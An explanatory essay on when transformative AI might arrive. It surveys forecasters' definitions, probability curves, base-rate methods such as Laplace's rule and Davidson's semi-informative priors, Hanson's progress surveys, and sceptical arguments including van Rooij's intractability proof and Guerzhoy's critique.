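# When transformative AI might arrive: the arguments for next year, for decades and for a century

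## What is being dated, and how a date is stated

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Researchers, company heads and forecasters publish estimates, known as timelines, of when such systems will arrive. Well-informed people's estimates differ by more than a century.

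The nearest possibility is arrival within months, inside a project that outsiders cannot see. A laboratory would hand its research over to its AI systems, those systems would build better successors, and everyone else would find out afterwards. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Robert Wiblin in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He could not quite rule out that it had "already happened behind closed doors" either, though he thought that unlikely. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that a breakthrough might come tomorrow or another ten years might pass. These are claims about what is possible. The firmer near dates come from people who expect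 the work to happen more or less in view. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027 (quoted in Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Forethought, 2026).

Others expect to wait several decades. Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, gives even odds that remote work will be fully automated by 2045. His colleague Matthew Barnett introduces him in their *Disagreements on AGI timelines* as the most conservative person at Epoch on the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years, as they write in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay written jointly with people who hold much shorter timelines. Their reason is that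 very capable AI has to learn from contact with the real world, which limits how quickly it can improve. An AI researcher writing in Scroll.in expects to wait at least fifty years because several breakthroughs are still missing and nobody can schedule them.

The economist Robin Hanson represents the century position. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gives a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He left physics for AI research as a young man because the demonstrations of the early 1980s impressed him, and he now thinks that similar demonstrations have come along every decade since 1950. He prefers to measure progress by how much the world economy pays for the contribution of AI compared with that of human workers. That fraction was tiny and rising slowly when he wrote. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would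 not come within thirty years, and in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had allowed that it might be several centuries off. He still thinks the world economy could double every few months once factories can make the AI workers that run factories.

### Different events under similar names

Part of this spread comes from people dating different things. In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser made the loose idea of "high-level machine intelligence" precise by requiring a machine to equal the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He pointed out that somebody interested in unemployment would do better to ask about 70% of occupations, with twelve months of training, at human cost. Somebody afraid of losing control of AI would pick a few dangerous occupations,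 such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker at any price, which could happen years before the same machine met Muehlhauser's first definition.

The milestones that forecasters use vary just as widely. A common one is AI that could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, which wouldn't require robots. Katja Grace and colleagues, who survey AI researchers, ask instead about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work such as plumbing, and the machines' running costs, such as electricity, count too. In the Asterisk essay, "strong AGI" means systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and cheaper. Another milestone is the automation of AI research. It covers only one profession, so it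 could come well before the others, and those who expect it to speed up everything else watch it most closely.

Other forecasts date economic milestones. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives world economic growth above 30% a year as one threshold. At that rate output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with Hanson's estimate of fifteen years at present. Growth that fast would require changes in power stations, factories and customers as well as clever software.

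Ord's own definition of transformative AI is systems that could take over the world if their goals went wrong, and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because plans that mature before such systems arrive can still matter in the way their makers intended, while later ones probably can't.

The definition of the event can shift a forecast by decades. In Grace's 2023 survey, two wordings of nearly the same event drew median answers more than sixty years apart. Ord imagines that a laboratory trains a system more intelligent than any human. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who would still lack the experience, contacts and trust that a senior job requires, and he guesses that acquiring them would take anything from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Two forecasters who agree about every technical fact could therefore name years two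 decades apart, if one is dating the laboratory result and the other the point at which the system could hold a senior job.

Scott Alexander provides a third case in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He estimates the gap between AGI and a much stronger AI that could make a century of technological progress in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. On those odds, if AGI were certain to arrive in 2032, the stronger system would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2082. At the other extreme, a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI, which would put the arrival of AGI in the past.

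If an AI system is developed in secret, the date it is built may differ from the date the public learns of it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* points readers to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested "and publicly announced". A secret system would not settle that question, however capable it was. The hidden-project position therefore needs a separate forecast for each date.

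Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. In 2023, Erdil and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, answered the same question about 99% of remote jobs, but their medians were very far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor share a definition of strong AGI with Kokotajlo and his co-authors, but the two groups disagree about whether anyone can build it in a laboratory.

### A forecast is a curve

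A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The curve usually starts low, peaks within a few years and then declines over decades. It has this long tail because the event cannot happen before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

Four terms describe such a curve. The mode is its peak, the most likely date. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The 80% interval runs from the date by which she gives a 10% chance to the date by which she gives 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the event falls outside it. The fourth term is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened before then. If F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, the chance for the following year is (F(t + 1) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), which is the probability of arrival in that year divided by the probability of no arrival before it.

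An invented example shows how these can differ. A forecaster's median is ten years away, and her curve is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Her curve peaks only 3.7 years from now, but she gives just a 16% chance of arrival by then. Her 80% interval runs from 2.8 to 36 years.

| Years from now | Chance that it has arrived | Chance in the following year, if it has not |
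|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 11% | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 | 76% | 6% |
| 30 | 86% | 5% |

Suppose she tells a minister "ten years". He will probably hear something like "eight to twelve", but on her curve that window holds only 16% of the probability. Telling him "about four years", the peak of the curve, would be no more helpful, since even the most likely single year has a chance below 7%. If ten years pass without the event, she should not abandon her view, because half of her curve lay beyond that point. The midpoint of that remaining half is almost another ten years away. A forecaster can therefore say "ten years away" twice, a decade apart, without contradicting herself. A forecaster with no insight would also say this, so the repetition proves little.

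The curve also explains some disagreements. This forecaster sees a 24% chance of transformative AI within five years, which is enough to worry about, but she also thinks it is about twice as likely to take more than ten years as less than five. Ord thinks much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of one such curve, with worried people talking about its left side and cautious people about its bulk. Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Kokotajlo's peaks in 2028, for example, although he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

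Stating a forecast as a single year also causes problems after that year has passed. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025, as an illustration of an early arrival, and their median dates were already later than 2027. Many newspapers reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as a refutation.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to "long" timelines

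The mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good both proposed versions of the idea behind all these dates in the middle of the twentieth century. Good's 1965 version is the one that lasted. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century.

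Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the name "singularity" for the point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee. In a 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted single years, 2029 for human-level AI and, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), 2045 for the singularity. His dates put sixteen years between two events that people often treat as one. The first could also happen without the second, since machines might reach human level and then improve at an unremarkable pace.

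For most of this history, people argued over whether the matter deserved attention at all. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until its 2023 crisis, described the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", published in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that very advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and that preparation should start because it could take as long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of it coming in the next thirty years. In 2016 an author needed 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% that it would arrive by 2036. By 2025 many of the people on the "long" side were saying ten or twenty years, which used to count as "short".

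Her observation holds best for people close to the AI industry. A reader made this point in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon do their jobs, and the physicists laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists may have known too little about AI, but added that people in AI may know too little about physics. Hanson, too, still gives dates as late as the old "long" camp did, or much later.

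### Deep uncertainty

A curve can be wide even when the process behind it is well understood. For a single radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years, the 80% interval for decay runs from about a year and a half to thirty-three years, roughly as wide as the invented forecast above. Physicists agree on these figures because they all use the same model and have checked it against countless other atoms. The throw of a die is the same kind of known risk, since the odds are known even though the result is uncertain.

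Researchers who study long-range decisions, in fields such as climate and water supply, call the harder case deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, in a 2003 book for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. Warren Walker and colleagues place it near the top of a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance. Lower on the scale, an analyst can list the possible futures and attach a probability to each. In deep uncertainty she may still be able to list them, but she has no agreed way to say how likely they are, and in the most extreme cases she can't be sure her list contains the future that will happen.

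AI timelines meet the first two parts of the definition. Hanson reasons from what the economy pays for, Narayanan and Kapoor from how fast new technologies spread and improve through use, and *AI 2027* from what happens once AI automates AI research. These are rival models, and transformative AI arrives only once, so no set of past cases can show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

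In 2016 Muehlhauser noticed that when he changed a colleague's mind about one piece of an argument, such as what to learn from failed past predictions, the colleague's overall date rarely moved. He suspected that his colleagues' dates had not come from their stated reasons, and that the same might be true of his own. His 70% interval at the time ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that "unstable and uncertain". A forecaster in this position can still draw a curve, as Ord and Kokotajlo do, but the curve is a judgement, and another informed person can draw a different one from the same evidence.

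## Base rates: how long the search has run and how far it has come

A forecaster who trusts none of these rival models can still start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. She can ignore how AI systems work and what they can do, and reason only from the fact that researchers have tried to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop began the field in 1956 and have not yet succeeded. She can also ask people who have spent decades in the field how far it has come. The simplest versions of these two approaches give waits of between seventy years and several centuries.

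### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. On these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises.

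The search for human-level AI is the same problem with the outcomes reversed, because every yearly trial so far has failed. Let f be the first-trial probability, the chance a person should have given to the very first year of effort before seeing any results. Laplace's assumption sets f at 1/2. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/S, where S = 1/f + n. To find the chance that the next k years all fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

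(S − 1)/S × S/(S + 1) × … × (S + k − 2)/(S + k − 1) = (S − 1)/(S + k − 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, and the result falls to one half when k equals S − 1, so the median wait is S − 1 years.

Seventy years have passed since 1956. With f = 1/2, S is 72 and the median wait is 71 years, about as long as the search has already run, which gives even odds of arrival by 2097. Each further year of failure moves the median date two years later, because a year has passed and S has grown by one, which adds a year to the median wait.

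Setting f = 1/2 is hard to defend for a project like this. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial. Two-year trials give an 83% chance of success in the first decade, and one-month trials give 99%. Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but chose f by looking at other technologies. He called the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting estimate that uses a little background knowledge and should then change with other evidence. This also solves the problem of trial length, because a shorter trial gets a smaller f.

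A first-trial probability is easier to judge as a waiting time. If f is 1/N, the formula gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 years, so someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given even odds of success by 2255. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the framework, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. Using a waiting time partly answers this objection, because the forecaster no longer has to think about a first trial, though she still has to choose the waiting time.

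From 2026, the formula gives these chances of success:

| First-trial probability | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 41% | 58% | 71 years |
| 1/100 | 6% | 23% | 37% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3% | 12% | 21% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 1,069 years |

Seventy years of failure reduce the estimates only slightly in the lower rows. At f = 1/2 they cut the chance of success in the next year from 50% to 1.4%, but at f = 1/300 they cut it only from 0.33% to 0.27%. The failures since 1956 therefore justify a very low probability for the coming decades only if one thought the problem extremely hard before anyone tried it. Davidson drew the same conclusion in 2021: a chance much below 5% by 2036 would have to rest on a belief that AGI takes hundreds or thousands of years.

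### Which past cases are comparable

The forecast then depends on f, and f depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Davidson used four reference classes and thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven successes in that class, with a median completion time of 75 years. To allow for the failures this list leaves out, he cautiously gave AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort, which corresponds to f = 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50% chance within fifty years, gives f = 1/50.

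Well-known mathematical conjectures have the best data. An open one has had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, so Davidson gave this class the least weight. He also considered technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been only two, f should be below about 1/130. His last class was a check on the method. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and a high f for each would predict frequent technological revolutions, which nobody expects. This suggested a ceiling of 1/100 for f.

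Davidson settled on 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought that a reasonable person could differ from his individual estimates by a factor of three or more. In the table above, a factor of about three in each direction moves the fifty-year chance from 12% down to 4% or up to 23%. He was estimating when programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He conceded that he would probably make the same judgements for a slightly easier or harder target, so this method can't distinguish between the milestones that other forecasters use.

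The starting date is also open to argument. With f = 1/300, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% if the search began in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, and 4.2% if it began in 1956. It drops to 2.3% with a start in 1650, when philosophers began trying to write down rational thought in symbols. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which gives 0.22%, but that figure counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance rose to about 3%.

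### Counting effort instead of years

A rule that counts calendar years also gives 1975 and 2025 the same weight, even though investment in AI has been uneven. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Muehlhauser quoted in 2016, thought that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

The obvious fix is to count each researcher's year of work as one trial. If f stays at Laplace's 1/2, the number of past trials becomes so large that f hardly matters, and the median wait is the time the total work takes to double. Davidson preferred to measure the field's growth by the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had risen by 11.4% a year for two decades. At that rate the total doubles in 6.4 years, so the median moves from 2097 to the early 2030s. In Davidson's test, with data to 2020, this change alone raised the chance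 of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%.

He rejected this version, because f = 1/2 is much too high and because he wanted a unit that allows for ideas getting harder to find. His preferred trial is a 1% increase in all the research done so far. The reasoning starts from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. As long as φ is below 1, A grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in that total raises A by the same percentage. If every such rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI, then so does every 1% increase in total research. Davidson admitted that this assumption is not trivial.

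A field that grows at a steady rate goes through the same number of these trials each year, so growth brings the date forward only if AI research is growing faster than the fields used to choose f. Davidson took 4.3% a year as the normal rate, based on the growth of American research between 1930 and 2014, and about 11% as the rate for AI. One year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years. Starting from 2026 with f = 1/300, this raises the chance of success within fifty years from 12% to 21% and cuts the median wait from 369 years to about 190.

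For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop a single system. Davidson began with what one dollar could buy in 1956 and ended with what GPT-3 used in 2020, an increase of nearly eighteen powers of ten. To convert computing power into research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. Since 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treated five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. He then assumed that the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036, which gave a probability of about 10% by that year. He raised it to 15% after considering some speculative estimates of the computation that a human childhood, or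 all of evolution, required.

His chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial and set aside a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Even with effort included, his central estimate doesn't reach 50% until well after 2100.

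Counting effort is easier to justify than counting years, since a field with a hundred times the staff ought to get further in a year. The size of the correction is much less certain. If research fields normally grow at 8.6% a year, as the fastest ones in Davidson's data did, his central estimate for the researcher version falls from 8% to about 5%. A forecaster who already had fast-growing fields in mind when she chose f would be counting their growth twice. The growth also has to stop at some point because, as one of the report's academic reviewers pointed out, a research workforce growing at a constant rate would eventually outnumber the human race. Once the workforce levels off, each further 1% takes longer than the one before, so counting effort raises the odds mostly for the years when funding and staff are growing quickly.

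### What the reviewers objected to

The same reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He disliked using a single probability, because it doesn't distinguish known odds, such as those of a fair coin, from deep uncertainty. He would have kept a set of rival probabilities, each with its own weight, instead of averaging them into one. He also thought the model couldn't handle events such as a government turning against AI research, or a country attacking a rival to stop it from building advanced AI first, very well. Davidson accepted that he had probably missed considerations of this kind and that the report was only one perspective.

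Hanson, another reviewer, complained about the presentation. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by observing that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the abstract and introduction, while readers of other papers have to search for them.

A more technical worry was that AGI may require several breakthroughs in a row, in which case the chance of success was close to zero in 1957 and changes after each one. Davidson's models of this sort gave much lower chances than the simple model in the early decades, but after about fifty years the two agreed to within a factor of two. The agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps are left. If she believes three major discoveries are still missing, she has a reason to predict a later date, but she is no longer using a base rate.

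The biggest limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that his only evidence about progress is whether AGI exists yet. With f = 1/300 and calendar years, the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 364 in 2020 and is 1 in 370 in 2026, regardless of what AI systems became able to do in between. That makes the method a poor guide to the next few years. It is more useful as a test of how much other evidence a person should need, and Karnofsky used it this way in *AI Timelines* when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy. He took the probabilities of 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060 as a sign that an early arrival should not be very surprising, arguing that the history of AI is short and investment in it is growing quickly.

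### How much of the distance AI has covered

Hanson's own method uses the evidence that Davidson left out. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, he described going back to a conference in his old research area. He guessed that in twenty years the area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

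A field that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years would need 200 years in total at that rate, so it has 180 left. If it covers only 5%, it would need 400 years and has 380 left. Hanson concluded that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries", if progress continued at the same rate.

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to other experts he met. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie's estimate of 20% for natural language processing, one of the highest, implies eighty more years. Wendy Hall, on computer-assisted training, and Aaron Dollar, on robotic grasping, both said less than 1%, which implies about two thousand years or more. But Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz said that programs for solving constraint problems had already reached human level twenty years earlier.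 Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived it at the start of the period, since anyone looking back can pick out the areas that happened to do well.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later extrapolated from the answers of Hanson's fifteen or so experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020. It did the same with the 107 usable answers to a similar question in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and got a median of only 36 years, or 2056.

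Experience accounts for much of the gap. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 survey had just eight of those, and their answers implied 142 years, while the answers of researchers with less than ten years' experience implied 24. Newcomers may overrate the work they have seen themselves. But the same gap would appear if everyone judged past progress correctly and it had recently sped up. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2011 and another 10% between 2011 and 2016. A veteran who expects the average speed of all twenty years to continue will predict about 113 more years, while a colleague who arrived in 2011 and expects the speed since then to continue will predict about 42.

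In the 2016 survey, 67% of researchers said that progress in their area was accelerating. So did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on this are known, and several of them dated the change to the previous few years. Even fairly modest acceleration greatly shortens the long forecasts. At the constant speed implied by an answer of 5%, the remaining 95% takes 380 years. If the speed doubles every twenty years, it takes about 77 years, and if it doubles every ten, about 48. Both sets of answers date from 2017 or earlier, and measurements of AI ability since 2024 show it improving faster than before. Hanson's forecast of centuries therefore depends on a constant speed that many of the people he asked would not have assumed.

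Whether or not progress has accelerated, Hanson's question is also hard to answer because nobody knows how much human-level AI requires. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success, from image recognition to the bar exam, teaches people how much more human-level AI involves, so the goal seems to move away almost as fast as AI approaches it. A researcher could then answer "10%" in every decade even if her field were making excellent progress. Hanson's instruction to use the old conception of the field only partly prevents this, because respondents still picture human-level ability using what they know now. Their answers could also overstate progress, if the remaining tasks turn out to be harder than anyone realised.

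Hanson's more recent median of about 2150 is far earlier than the date his survey implies, but he still relies on the outside view. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he argued that if progress comes without great leaps and nobody knows how much research is left, the field is more likely to be around halfway than five years from the end. In a search that lasts 150 years, a randomly chosen year has about a 3% chance of falling in the last five. That calculation gives every year equal weight, the same choice that produced the late dates from Laplace's rule. But if total research doubles every 6.4 years until the search succeeds, about 40% of all the work happens in the last five years.

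## Arguments about what still has to be discovered

Several well-known researchers have tried to identify what AI systems still lack, which base rates do not show. Most of them expect that finding it will take years or decades.

### World models, reliability and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. LeCun thinks that intelligence also needs a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it, and that language models don't have one.

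Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has restated LeCun's and other sceptical arguments in terms of the theory of computation. A large enough neural network could represent a world model, because it can approximate a wide range of functions. LeCun's claim must therefore be that a network won't learn one from text alone. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments reduce to claims of this kind. Nobody has proved them, and a successful system could refute them.

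In lectures in 2023, LeCun also argued that errors build up. Suppose that each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and that nothing can bring it back. An answer of n words then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, 37% of 1,000-word answers will be correct, but only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 words will be.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, estimates that AGI is about ten years away. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he complained that AI agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thinks these problems can be solved, and he bases his estimate on his sense of how long such problems usually take. At Tesla he learned that a demonstration that works 90% of the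 time is only a start. Getting from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%.

Patel's own worry is that language models can't learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he observed that employees become valuable by picking up context, studying their failures and making small improvements as they practise. A language model starts each session where its training stopped. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who must play from them without having practised. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work.

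The results of 2026 refute some of this, in particular the claim that systems built around language models can't reason their way through unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), 30% in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system scored about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

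LeCun's argument about errors has also fared badly. The research group METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least sixteen hours. A system doing that much work can easily write more than 10,000 words, and by LeCun's formula it would almost never succeed. It can succeed because it checks its work and goes back to fix early mistakes. LeCun could reply that these systems are more than language models, since developers also train them by trial and error and give them tools. If so, developers found at least part of what language models were missing within a few years.

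Karpathy's point about reliability holds up much better. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and an employee who failed half their tasks would soon lose the job. At OpenAI, people still had to step in on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). LeCun's claim about the physical world also holds up, because neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath requires a system to handle real objects.

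The evidence on Patel's argument is mixed. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% using features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the working text it can consult during a task. Better note-keeping therefore raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model, which suggests that notes can help more than the saxophone comparison implies. But these games are far shorter than a year in a job and have definite goals. Most jobs give much vaguer feedback, and no result so far shows an AI system improving over many months of work as a good employee does.

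### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues say they have formally proved that creating human-like AI is computationally intractable (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They conclude that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

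Roughly speaking, a problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. If the work grows as n³, an input of size 100 requires a million steps. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same input requires about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second 40,000 years.

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

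Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here Bₛ is the set of things a human might do in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

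Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, the solver could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this many times. If the best program beat chance, the first case would almost certainly hold, and otherwise the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out if problems of this type have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Under that assumption, Dr Ingenia's fast method cannot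 exist.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that D changes its meaning partway through the argument. D is human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof her method has to work on whatever samples the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and these may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s. For example, nobody expects a machine to learn the output of a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be as hard as possible to reverse.

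Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

He thinks the proof would be hard to repair. Its defenders would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is also highly structured (a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, for example), and a learning method can use that structure if its built-in preferences suit the structure. Defenders could point to some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret key, but they would then have to explain why an AI system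 needs to predict those messages to be intelligent.

His reply also undermines the claim that, because Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the real task must be at least as hard as hers. Perfect data makes her task easier than an actual engineer's, but having to cope with any possible data distribution may make it harder. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If that problem were intractable, their existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt that human-like intelligence is impossible to create, but evolution's pace is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. A valid version of the theorem wouldn't settle when transformative AI will arrive either, since a system could double the rate of scientific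 progress while behaving quite unlike a person.

### Ten steps multiplied together

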